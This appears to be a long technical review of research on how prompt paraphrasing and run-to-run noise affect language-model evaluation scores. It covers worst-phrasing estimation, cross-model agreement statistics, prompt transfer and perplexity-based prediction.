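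In some settings, rewording a prompt clearly changes the output more than rerunning it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that look at images of a robot at work and rate its progress on an instruction. The researchers ran each of 300 pairs of images and instructions ten times. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Squaring these gives a noise variance about 3% as large as the variance across paraphrases. This is good evidence for those models, but a single rating leaves less room for chance than an open-ended response such as a weekly exercise plan, so I wouldn't apply the 3% figure to open-ended requests.

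Comparing random variation with sensitivity to wording is cleanest when both are measured with the same settings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise by asking each question ten times in one standard wording with ordinary sampling, and measures sensitivity to wording with 30 versions of the prompt at temperature zero. Temperature zero keeps random sampling out of the wording figure, but a small shift in the model's preference can still change its answer completely, so the two standard deviations are not quite on the same scale.

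### Noise from the judge

Messing examined the safety benchmark AILuminate, using ratings by three judge models of 141 responses from four chatbots. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judges' instructions on its own for less than 0.5%. Rating safety is a different task from measuring a win rate, but these figures are a reason to worry about any worst score that relies on one judge, as those of Cao and colleagues do, because another judge might pick a different phrasing as the worst.

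In that study, repeated calls gave quite different ratings for individual responses, but this noise contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average because it cancels over 141 responses. It would not cancel in a worst-prompt score, which takes the minimum for each case before averaging.

The best use of a fixed number of model calls therefore depends on whether the goal is to measure average performance or performance on the worst phrasing. On MMLU, Messing found that running every question three times gave an estimate of average accuracy with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spread the calls over more questions and wordings. Repeats are wasteful for estimating the average, but they are the only way to tell a bad phrasing from an unlucky run when looking for the worst phrasing of each case.

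### Rankings that change with the questions

Noise also comes from the choice of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang splits the variance of a benchmark score into data variance, which comes from the particular questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model's varying answers. Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction variance. When two models answer the same questions, much of the effect of question difficulty cancels, and prediction variance is typically the larger of the two. Comparing two templates on the same questions is also a paired comparison, so prediction variance probably matters a good deal there too.

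Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measure the part of the variation that comes from the choice of questions. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K and MMLU, and scored them with three small open-weight models on five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The models decoded greedily, so the random seeds changed only which questions were used.

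The best prompt changed from one subset of questions to another. On 200 MMLU questions, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five subsets. For Phi-3-mini on 200 GSM8K questions, the rankings from different subsets had an average correlation of 0.906, where 1 means identical, but no prompt came first in more than two of the five. Rankings can be highly correlated even when the winner is unreliable, because the changes happen mostly among prompts of similar quality. Du and colleagues found that clearly poor prompts could still be identified.

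That is mildly encouraging for worst-template performance, since the worst template sometimes scores far below the others. Case-by-case scores are harder to rank because a phrasing of a single case, run once, is scored on one answer, while each template's score in this study averages at least 50.

### Scoring the worst phrasing on fresh runs

The standard remedy is to pick the worst phrasing from one set of runs and score it on a separate set. In the 30% example, the first set always contains phrasings that seem to fail. On fresh runs, the chosen phrasing succeeds 30% of the time, like all the others, so the gap disappears.

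The method finds a phrasing that really is worse only with enough runs. Suppose ten phrasings of a case each succeed 70% of the time and an eleventh succeeds 20% of the time, so the true worst score is 20%.

| Runs per phrasing when choosing | Average lowest score on those runs | Average score of the chosen phrasing on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 58% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 23% |

With one run per phrasing, several of the good phrasings usually fail as well, and the researcher picks the truly bad one only about a quarter of the time. The fresh score is then far too high. With ten runs per phrasing, the researcher picks correctly 94% of the time.

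On average, the two columns always lie on either side of the true worst-prompt score. The lowest noisy score is biased downwards because bad luck helps decide which score is lowest. The fresh score is biased upwards because the chosen phrasing may not be the worst one. Publishing both would give readers a range, and a wide range would mean that the study needs more runs. The bad phrasing in this example is easy to detect because it scores 50 points below the rest, but smaller differences take many more runs to detect. A formal guarantee about untested phrasings raises further questions of sample size, which belong to the statistical theory.

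Du and colleagues use a similar separation when they look for the best prompt, choosing it on four subsets of questions and scoring it on the fifth. They compare choosing the prompt with the highest average against choosing the one with the highest average minus one standard error, which penalises prompts whose scores vary more. Across 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, the second rule did better in six, worse in four and the same in eight. They describe the second rule as consistently matching or improving on the simple average for GSM8K, but it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K combinations. Five subsets are too few to rank the two rules.

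### A ceiling for any predictor

Noise also limits how accurately any method can predict which phrasing will score higher. Suppose that, in each pair of phrasings of a case, the better one scores higher in 60% of noisy comparisons. A predictor that always picks the better phrasing would then have a pairwise accuracy of 60%, because the worse phrasing scores higher by chance in the other 40%.

The ceiling can be estimated by running everything twice. If the better phrasing wins with probability q, two independent comparisons agree with probability

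a = q² + (1 − q)².

With q at 60% this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%.

| Chance that the better phrasing wins, and highest possible pairwise accuracy | How often two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

A predictor can still be useful when two runs agree on only 52% of pairs. Solving the formula for the ceiling gives q = ½ + ½√(2a − 1), where a is the measured agreement, so 52% agreement gives a ceiling of 60%. This is exact only if every pair is equally noisy. If half the pairs are certain and half are coin flips, two runs agree 75% of the time and the true ceiling is 75%, but the formula gives 85%. In general, the formula gives the highest value the ceiling could have.

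Repeated runs raise the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. If researchers decide which phrasing is better by a majority of five comparisons instead of one, a perfect predictor's accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. With 25 comparisons, it rises to 85%.

An accuracy near 50% is hard to interpret without repeated runs. If noise in the scores limits accuracy to 60%, a predictor that scores 55% has achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, but if the limit is 95%, it has achieved very little of it. Cao and colleagues scored their predictors against the measured ranking of phrasings but do not report how often that ranking would repeat. Their negative results on prediction may reflect weak predictors, noisy scores or both.

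### A user also gets a single run

A reasonable objection to removing the noise is that doing so leaves out some of the bad answers people actually receive. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets one answer from one run, and if it is bad, they don't care whether the wording or chance was responsible.

This argument is a good reason to report how often a model fails on a single run, but a weaker reason to take the minimum of eleven runs. If a model has a 30% chance of success under every wording, it fails a user 70% of the time, and the average score already shows this. A worst score of zero is the result for someone who asks eleven times and keeps the worst answer.

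The cause of a bad answer also affects what the user should do next. Haase and colleagues point out that people who dislike an answer may not need to revise their prompt, since running it again can give a substantially different result. Rerunning works well when the bad answer was due to chance and less well when the prompt is badly phrased. A user who can recognise a good answer needs 1.4 attempts on average to get one if the prompt succeeds 70% of the time, and five if it succeeds 20% of the time.

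The fresh-run method estimates the worst phrasing's success rate over many runs, which is the relevant number for a person who happens to choose that phrasing and asks once.

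## Comparisons across models of which phrasings fail

Cao and colleagues compared seven models on RobustAlpacaEval, which words each case in eleven ways. They checked whether the models had the same worst phrasings, whether the eleven phrasings fell in a similar order of performance for each model, and whether scores varied widely on the same cases. They found little in common and concluded that the worst prompts probably cannot be characterised without reference to a particular model. If so, a researcher could not identify bad phrasings on one model and use them to warn users of every other model.

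They also reported that models of the same family agree noticeably more than unrelated ones. That claim calls for more caution because two of the three statistics they used rise when fewer models are compared, and the families are small.

### Overlap of the worst phrasings

Let W_m(D, k) be the set of the k lowest-scoring phrasings of every case in the benchmark D for model m. The overlap rate for a group of models M is

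R(M, k, D) = |⋂ W_m(D, k)| / (k × |D|),

where the intersection runs over all models in M. The rate is 1 if the models share the same worst k phrasings on every case and 0 if they share none.

Models with unrelated rankings can still share their worst phrasings by chance. A phrasing that ranks last of 11 for one model has a 1 in 11 chance of ranking last for another, and a 1 in 121 chance of ranking last for two others. In general, a phrasing among one model's worst k has a (k/11)^(m−1) chance of being among the worst k for all m models.

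| Models compared | Shared worst phrasing | Chance | Shared among the worst two | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 13% | 9.1% | below 20% | 18.2% |
| Three Llama models | 2% | 0.8% | below 10% | 3.3% |
| All seven | nearly 0 | below 0.01% | nearly 0 | below 0.01% |

Gemma's overlap is much larger than Llama's mostly because it is measured across two models instead of three. The benchmark has about 100 cases, and the two Gemma models shared a worst phrasing on about 13 of them, against 9 expected by chance. Unrelated rankings would match at least that often about one time in eight. The three Llama models shared a worst phrasing on 2 cases, against 1 expected by chance. The near-zero overlap across all seven models is uninformative, since even fairly similar models would rarely all share one.

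### Agreement on the whole ranking

Looking only at the last place throws away most of the data. Kendall's W uses the whole ranking. It measures how far several judges agree when they rank the same items, and here the judges are the models and the items are the phrasings of one case. With m models and n phrasings,

W = 12 × Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n)),

where R_i is the sum of the ranks that the models give phrasing i, and R̄ is the average of those sums. Suppose two models rank three phrasings. If both rank them 1, 2, 3, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second model ranks them 3, 2, 1, every sum is 4 and W is 0. If it ranks them 2, 1, 3, the sums are 3, 3 and 6, and W is 0.75.

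Unrelated rankings do not give a W of 0. The rank sums of random rankings still differ a little, and the expected value of W works out at exactly 1/m. For two models that is 0.5, and for seven it is 0.14. To compare groups of different sizes, W has to be converted into the average rank correlation between pairs of models, which is 0 for unrelated rankings whatever the group's size:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

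| Models compared | Number | W | W expected by chance | Average correlation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, 7B, 13B and 70B | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral, one 7B model each | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All seven | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Cao and colleagues took the drop in W from 0.548 to 0.238 as a sign that models from different families agree much less. In the last column, the two Gemma models agree no better than the whole group. The fairest test of a family effect compares the three Llamas with the three unrelated 7B models, because the groups are the same size. Agreement is 0.06 higher among the Llamas, so there may be a small family effect, but it is much smaller than the drop in W suggests.

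The agreement is weak but probably real. If two models were unrelated, their average correlation over 100 cases would be as high as Gemma's only about once in a thousand tries, and the larger groups are even further from zero. But some of the agreement may come from slightly defective paraphrases, which would lower every model's score, or from using the same judge for all seven models, rather than from the models' own reactions to wording.

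The paper's verbal labels add to the confusion. Cao and colleagues call a W between 0.1 and 0.3 weak agreement, between 0.3 and 0.5 moderate, and above 0.5 strong. For two models, the correlation between their rankings is 2W − 1, so "weak agreement" covers correlations from −0.8 to −0.4, and "moderate agreement" covers −0.4 to 0. By these labels, the Gemma models agreed weakly or moderately on 36% of cases, but on those cases they tended to rank the phrasings in opposite orders.

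Correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 between models are of little practical use. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two phrasings for one model is also the better one for another model only 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models' underlying rankings of phrasings could agree more than this, since the measured rankings apparently come from single noisy runs. If half of the variation within cases is run-to-run noise, the underlying correlations are about twice as large, between 0.2 and 0.3. Ties would also lower W, because the formula above does not correct for them. Exact ties are probably rare with win rates such as 0.0005, but many of the weaker models' scores are close to zero, where the order of phrasings means very little.

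The data show that one run of one model is a poor guide to which phrasings fail in one run of another, but they do not rule out features that make a phrasing bad for most models. Cao and colleagues concluded that they do, and so did not analyze sentence length, syntax or word choice.

### Cases whose scores vary

Models might disagree about which phrasing is bad and still have trouble with the same cases. Cao and colleagues call a case *sensitive* for a model if the gap between its best and worst phrasing exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If S_i and S_j are the sets of sensitive cases for two models, their overlap is

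IoU = |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|,

the number of cases sensitive for both divided by the number sensitive for at least one. IoU stands for "intersection over union". They average it over all pairs of models, so the number of models does not distort it.

The IoU across all seven models is below 0.2, and in every group it falls as the threshold rises. The paper interprets this fall as evidence that a model's most sensitive cases are unique to it. But the IoU would fall even if the models' sensitive cases were unrelated, because a higher threshold leaves fewer sensitive cases, and smaller sets overlap less by chance. If a share p of cases is sensitive for each of two unrelated models, the expected IoU is p / (2 − p).

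| Share of cases sensitive for each model | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.05 |

Without the share of sensitive cases for each model, an IoU below 0.2 could mean anything from no relation to a strong one.

The evidence for a family effect is stronger here. The IoU is much higher within the Llama and Gemma families than among the 7B models of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which have similar overall scores. Related models may therefore be unstable on the same requests even though their worst wordings differ. Shared difficulty could explain part of this, because related models probably fail the same cases under every phrasing, and those cases don't count as unstable.

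### One word with opposite effects

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues wrote about 240 valid paraphrases of the instruction for each of ten simple language tasks and ran 16 open-weight models on them. They then looked at pairs of instructions that differ by one word or punctuation mark to see how such a small change affects different models.

One task is to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction had these average effects on the five sizes of Flan-T5, a model family from Google:

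| Flan-T5 size | Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, points | +12 | −4 | −28 | +46 | −1 |

For one pair of instructions, the large model's score fell from 54% to 12% while the XL model's rose from 19% to 81%. These percentages fit a test with 26 items, presumably one for each letter of the alphabet, so the large model lost about 11 correct answers and the XL model gained about 16. Chance is unlikely to explain changes of that size. Twelve of the 16 models changed by less than ten points on average. The two models that changed most were from the same family and changed in opposite directions.

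Other changes hurt several models and helped almost none. Putting "Q: " in front of the instruction, which is a formatting change rather than a paraphrase, lowered the scores of six of the 16 models by 20 to 61 points, and the largest gain for any model was 4 points. Among OpenAI's models, replacing "word" with "term" in "Create a word that excludes the letter" lowered the accuracy of all three models in the comparison by 38 to 50 points. Mizrahi and colleagues chose their OpenAI examples because the differences were large, so these examples show that shared bad wordings exist but not how common they are.

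A phrasing that affects models differently can change how they rank. On a task about homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under an equivalent one. On a harder task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. These examples are extreme because the researchers illustrated each benchmark with the pair of templates whose results differed most, out of about 15,000 possible pairs for a typical task. They also scored each template on 100 samples, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, enough to swap the ranks of models of similar quality.

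Mizrahi and colleagues also report Kendall's W, but they treat the templates as judges and the models as items, so W measures whether different templates rank the models the same way. It ranges from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on harder reasoning tasks. With around 200 judges, the W expected by chance is close to zero, so these values need almost no correction. A W of 0.54 here means that two templates' rankings of the models have an average correlation of about 0.54, while nearly the same W for the two Gemma models means a correlation of 0.10. The ranking of models depends somewhat on the template, but much less than the ranking of phrasings depends on the model.

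### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Automatic prompt optimisation software proposes new versions of a prompt, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. Researchers often test whether a prompt tuned for one model also helps another. These tests focus on prompts that work well rather than those that fail, but they also bear on whether a prompt's effect depends on the prompt alone or on the model it is used with.

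In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message) for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on the model's mistakes. They then ran each model with the prompts tuned for the other ten and tested it on 400 questions from ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another.

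On average, a prompt borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the plain starting prompt. Although this average drop was small, a borrowed prompt changed about one in ten of a model's answers. Transfer could also work well from one model to another but badly in the reverse direction.

The results for chess are more favourable. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. They tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven, for 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

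Whether a tuned prompt helps other models depends largely on which model it was tuned for. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of generating text, helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average DeepSeek reached with the best method tuned on it directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but hurt five of the other seven. Without Jev's prompt, there are 24 gains, 16 losses and two ties, which is not far from even.

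Elsewhere, borrowed prompts keep part of their benefit:

- In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), researchers evolved sets of prompts to make creative answers more varied. Prompts evolved on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B kept only 64% to 67% of the gain in diversity that Qwen3-1.7B got from its own prompts. Prompts evolved on Qwen3-1.7B helped two larger Qwen models on every measure.
- In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts tuned on three other image-reading models scored between 71.5 and 73.1 on Qwen3.5-4B. The same method's prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself scored 75.0, and a prompt tuned on it with a rival method scored 70.3.
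- Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, report that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 with their method, GRACE, transfer better than those of competing methods. GRACE shortens a prompt whenever five proposed changes in a row fail to help, and cuts details that apply only to particular examples. That could plausibly make the result less specific to one model as well.

Tuned prompts transfer between models better than the RobustAlpacaEval rankings would suggest, probably because they add information instead of only rewording the task. The prompts in the chess study contain advice about what to check before moving, and some include solved examples. Lesort and colleagues started from a single sentence asking for the best move, which left much room for added advice to help. Useful information can help many models, but it may be peculiar to one model that it does better with "lacks"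 than with "excludes". A developer who moves a tuned prompt to a new model therefore probably keeps some of the benefit of its content but little of the benefit of its exact wording.

### Hard cases carry over better than bad phrasings

Models agree much more about the questions themselves than about the effect of a prompt. Chlenski and colleagues measured this on the same models and the same 400 ANLI questions. For each question they computed the log-odds, which measures how strongly a model's probabilities favour one answer over another. They then recorded how far the log-odds moved when they replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives.

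The comparison between models uses r², the share of the variation in one model's figures that a straight-line fit from another model's figures explains. Averaged over all pairs of models, r² was 0.48 for the log-odds under the ten alternative prompts and 0.09 for the shifts that the new prompts caused. One model's answer to a question therefore helps a good deal in predicting another model's answer, but the effect of a new prompt on one model's answer helps little in predicting its effect on another's.

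Run-to-run noise can't explain most of this gap, because the researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. In a related experiment on yes/no questions, repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.91. However, the ten prompts are alternative instructions written by an optimiser, so the 0.09 is not a direct estimate for paraphrases.

Two good models will agree on answers simply because both are right, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that they find the same questions difficult. The chess study has more direct evidence about difficulty. Its puzzles have ratings that estimate how hard they are for human players, and Lesort and colleagues found that the language models solved the higher-rated puzzles less often. Even tuning the prompts rarely produced additional complete solutions to puzzles rated above 2200.

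Hard cases collected on one model are therefore likely to be useful for testing the next, but bad phrasings collected the same way mostly are not.

### Replacing a model under an existing prompt

Companies often keep a prompt when they switch models, for instance when a provider retires an old version. The comparisons above suggest that most of what companies learned about wording by testing the old model will not apply to the new one.

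Llama-2-70B-chat's best phrasing of each case scored about 26 points above its average. If a developer chose those phrasings and then switched to a model whose rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the old ones, the phrasings would on average score about 3 points above that model's average, assuming its scores vary about as much. The switch would account for less than the full 23-point drop, because some of the original 26 points were due to chance and would have disappeared on a second run of the old model.

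A model's sensitivity to rewording does not necessarily carry over to its successor from the same company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers to the ANLI questions, with an r² of about 0.84. But when Chlenski and colleagues changed the system prompt, the shifts in the two models' log-odds were nearly unrelated, with an r² below 0.1 for every set of prompts they tried. The shifts were more closely related between Llama models, with an r² of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for pairs from different families. A developer who compared the two GPT models only under the current prompt would see close agreement but learn little about how the new one handles a rewording.

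The sensible procedure when changing models is to keep the test cases and rescore all the phrasings, including those that failed on the old model. Flan-T5-XL did best with the wording that Flan-T5-large handled badly, so a previously rejected phrasing may be the best one for the new model. Retesting only the prompt in use shows whether it still works, but not whether small changes to its wording would make the new model fail.

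Comparing phrasings does not require running every phrasing on every case. To find the best of roughly 175 templates for each task, Mizrahi and colleagues scored all of them on ten examples, kept the top 100 for ten more, and ran only the top ten on the remaining examples. The same schedule can be used to search for the worst template by keeping the lowest scorers. With only ten examples, an early round can easily drop the best or worst template. Mizrahi and colleagues also advise checking the chosen prompt on new samples.

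They also found that filtering out faulty machine-written paraphrases by hand hardly changed how models ranked on average or best performance, although 10% to 16% of the paraphrases were faulty. A developer comparing candidate models on those measures can probably skip the manual check, but it is still necessary for worst-case scores.

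## Predicting failures from a prompt's wording and perplexity

Phrasings that work badly on one model rarely do so on another, but a warning sign computed separately for each model could still predict failures. The obvious candidate is perplexity, and others are properties of the text, such as sentence length or technical vocabulary. The evidence for all of them is better in studies that compare templates over a whole task than in studies that compare phrasings of one case.

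### Perplexity and the choice of template

Gonen and colleagues wanted to test whether familiar prompts work better. They first tried to count how often their prompts occurred in the training data, but only 9 of 108 prompts for a news-sorting task appeared word for word in the data used to train Meta's OPT models. So they used perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity.

The researchers tested three sizes of OPT, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, and the multilingual model Bloom, which has 176 billion. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were translating single words, naming opposites and seven kinds of classification. For each task, the researchers wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back. This produced 94 to 178 prompts per task.

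They computed the perplexity of each prompt together with its input, leaving out the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. They correlated this average with the prompt's performance on the same inputs. If familiar prompts work better, the correlation should be negative. The table shows the correlations with accuracy for the two largest models.

| Classification task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
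|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA (grammar) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 |

Twelve of the fourteen correlations are negative, which supports the hypothesis, but their strength varies widely. Perplexity accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy between OPT's prompts on AG News but only 4% on Newspop, OPT's median task.

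The translation results look more consistent, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48 for OPT-175B in all nine languages. However, these are nearly one result repeated nine times, since the prompts differ only in the name of the language. Part of the correlation also comes from quotation marks. Prompts that put them around the words had lower perplexity and did better, and among those prompts alone the correlation shrinks to between −0.28 and −0.38.

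Gonen and colleagues turned the finding into a method called SPELL, which ranks a pool of prompts by perplexity and keeps the lowest few. The three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points on OPT-175B and 2.3 on Bloom. Without Newspop, OPT's average gain falls to about 0.4 points. On AG News, Bloom scored 12.5 points lower with SPELL's prompts than with the handwritten ones. SPELL is a reasonable way to shortlist templates when no labelled data exist, but it doesn't replace testing them.

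Perplexity also fails to predict many of the differences between models in which prompts work best. On average, OPT-175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

### Changing one grammatical feature at a time

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote 550 prompts by hand in matched sets, and the prompts in each set differed in one respect, such as tense, mood, voice, modal verb or choice of synonym. They tested five models, including two sizes of OPT, on six datasets with 500 samples each. Accuracy did not generally correlate with perplexity, word frequency, ambiguity or prompt length, and prompts with rare synonyms or more complex sentences often did better than simpler ones.

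Ordinary intuition does little to predict how the choice of modal verb affects accuracy. On a sentiment test, prompts with "must", such as "Must you find this movie review positive?", gave OPT-30B its best average accuracy of any modal verb (82.9%) and LLaMA-30B its worst (75.5%). Changing "may" to "might" lowered OPT-30B's accuracy by 16 points. The "must" question sounds like a complaint, so the prompts are not clean paraphrases of each other. But if familiar wording were what mattered, odd wording should do badly, and here it sometimes did best.

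The two studies likely disagree because they used different ranges of prompts. Averaging doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies compare templates. A large pool of machine paraphrases contains big differences, like the quotation marks in the translation task, while Leidinger and colleagues held most of those fixed. Perplexity may pick up a few large differences in format and content but be of little use for small changes in grammar.

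### Perplexity among phrasings of one case

Perplexity helps a user with a single question only if it separates the better phrasings of that question from the worse ones. Cao and colleagues tested this on RobustAlpacaEval by computing, for each case, the correlation between the perplexity of its eleven phrasings and their win rates. For the Llama models, about 45% of cases had a correlation between -0.3 and 0.3, and positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. Results for the Gemma and Mistral models were similar. They conclude that there is no definite link between perplexity and win rate.

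They also tried Min-K% probability, which other researchers developed to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages the log-likelihoods of only the least expected k% of tokens, on the reasoning that a few very surprising words suggest an unfamiliar text. The correlations with performance were positive, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, but weak and not statistically significant.

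The even split of signs is good evidence against a simple rule such as "choose the phrasing with the lowest perplexity". The 45% is harder to interpret because eleven points often produce a sizeable correlation by chance. If perplexity and score were unrelated and perplexity followed a bell curve, 63% of the correlations would be weaker than 0.3. Only 45% were, so moderate and strong correlations, both positive and negative, are more common than chance predicts. With about 100 cases, the share should typically vary by only about five points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

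Many of the win rates are close to zero, but this skew alone can't explain the result. If the perplexities are normally distributed and unrelated to the scores, the figure is the same 63% whatever the eleven scores are.

Outliers in perplexity can explain some of it. Suppose one phrasing has a far higher perplexity than the other ten, which are all about equal, and the model does well on five phrasings and badly on six. The correlation is +0.35 if the outlier is among the five good phrasings and −0.29 otherwise. Even if perplexity and performance were unrelated, about 45% of such cases would count as moderate, but none would count as strong. Cao and colleagues describe the cases as fairly evenly balanced across the degrees of correlation, which suggests that a good many are above 0.6, where only 5% would fall by chance.

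A third possibility is that the eleven phrasings are not independent. GPT-4 wrote the ten paraphrases of a request together, and some probably share a structure, such as putting the pasted text before the question. If phrasings with the same structure have similar perplexities and scores, the eleven phrasings provide less information than eleven independent ones would.

| Size of correlation | Unrelated data, 11 independent phrasings | Unrelated data, 6 independent phrasings |
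|---|---|---|
| Weak (below 0.3) | 63% | 44% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.6) | 32% | 35% |
| Strong (above 0.6) | 5% | 21% |

The right-hand column looks a lot like the reported pattern. This is only suggestive, but it shows that the excess can occur without any real link between perplexity and quality.

Finally, the link between perplexity and performance may be real but differ in direction from case to case. Familiar wording might draw a stock answer, which the judge would prefer for a routine email but mark down for a short story. Testing new paraphrases of the same cases would help separate these explanations. If the direction depends on the case, a case with a positive correlation should usually show one again, whereas if the correlations come from accidental groupings of phrasings, their signs should vary by chance.

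Even a real link of this kind wouldn't help someone with a new question, because they wouldn't know whether to choose the phrasing with lower or higher perplexity.

### Why a template-level correlation can vanish within cases

The results of Gonen and colleagues may be compatible with those of Cao and colleagues. Averaging over 1,000 inputs for each template cancels most of what is particular to each input, including run-to-run noise, and can reveal a tendency too small to see in any one case.

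Suppose that a share λ of the variation between phrasings of a case comes from a general quality of the template, the same for every input, and the rest is specific to the case or due to chance. If perplexity has a correlation of ρ with the general quality and none with the rest, its correlation with the score is

- within one case: ρ√λ
- averaged over N cases: ρ√( λ / (λ + (1 − λ)/N) ).

With ρ = −0.8, λ = 1% and N = 1,000, the correlation for the averages is −0.76, about as strong as the AG News result. The correlation within a case is −0.08, which means that the one with lower perplexity of two phrasings is better about 53% of the time. If each case has eleven phrasings, the correlation would be negative in roughly 60% of cases and positive in 40%. With 100 cases, that is hard to tell from an even split.

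A tendency that is nearly useless to a person asking one question could therefore still help a company choose among a hundred templates for thousands of inputs.

Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, since Leidinger and colleagues also averaged over inputs and still found no general link. The models also differ. OPT and Bloom only continue text, so how closely a prompt resembles their training data may matter more for them than for chat models trained on many styles of instruction. The studies also used different outcome measures. Gonen and colleagues measured the probability of a correct label, while Cao and colleagues measured a judge's preference between long answers.

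### PromptSET

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of predicting whether a model will answer a given prompt correctly. Its dataset, PromptSET, has 11,469 questions taken from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from several documents. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo wrote nine variations of each question, bringing the total to 114,690 prompts, and then answered them. The researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with the known one, and set aside 30% of the questions for testing.

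Three kinds of predictor were tested. The first was self-assessment, in which a language model was asked whether it could answer the prompt. The second was a text classifier trained on the labelled prompts. The third kind came from query performance prediction, a branch of search-engine research that estimates how good the results for a query will be. Some of these methods only measure how specific the query's words are, and another learns from labelled examples.

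The table gives ranges where the paper's two sets of results differ. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that the method finds), and a perfect score is 1. The last row is derived from the other rows and is not one of the paper's baselines. This is possible because a method's accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of prompts that the model answered correctly.

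| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment by Mistral | 50–52% | 37% | 0.20 |
| Self-assessment by Llama | 47–49% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Trained text classifier | 66% | 53% | 0.36–0.38 |
| Word specificity (four measures) | 48–51% | 53–57% | 0.15–0.21 |
| Trained query performance predictor | 65–66% | 71% | 0.31–0.32 |
| Always predicting a wrong answer | 52–55% | 89% | 0 |

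The models answered only about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts correctly, so every method is less accurate there than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule has an F1 of zero because it never identifies a good prompt, but its higher accuracy makes the 71% weak evidence that a method can predict failures. Llama's self-assessment predicted success on about 93% of the same prompts. The text classifier's HotpotQA figures are also suspect, because the paper gives it a recall of 1.7% in one set of results and an F1 of 0.36, and a recall that low limits F1 to about 0.03.

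On TriviaQA, the two trained methods beat the constant guess by 10 to 14 points. This modest gain may have little to do with wording. PromptSET contains ten phrasings of each question, but the scoring pools all the prompts, so a method can do well by recognising hard questions and giving all ten phrasings of a question the same prediction. A test of sensitivity to wording would require the predictor to pick out the successful phrasings of questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. The figures are therefore not comparable with the pairwise accuracy that Cao and colleagues report.

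Some variations also change the question. One original prompt asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum). The variation asks at which "geographical location" they meet, and the model's answer, "Sudan's confluence", counts as a failure. It is a bad answer, but the rewording removed the clue that the answer should be a city.

### Types of paraphrase

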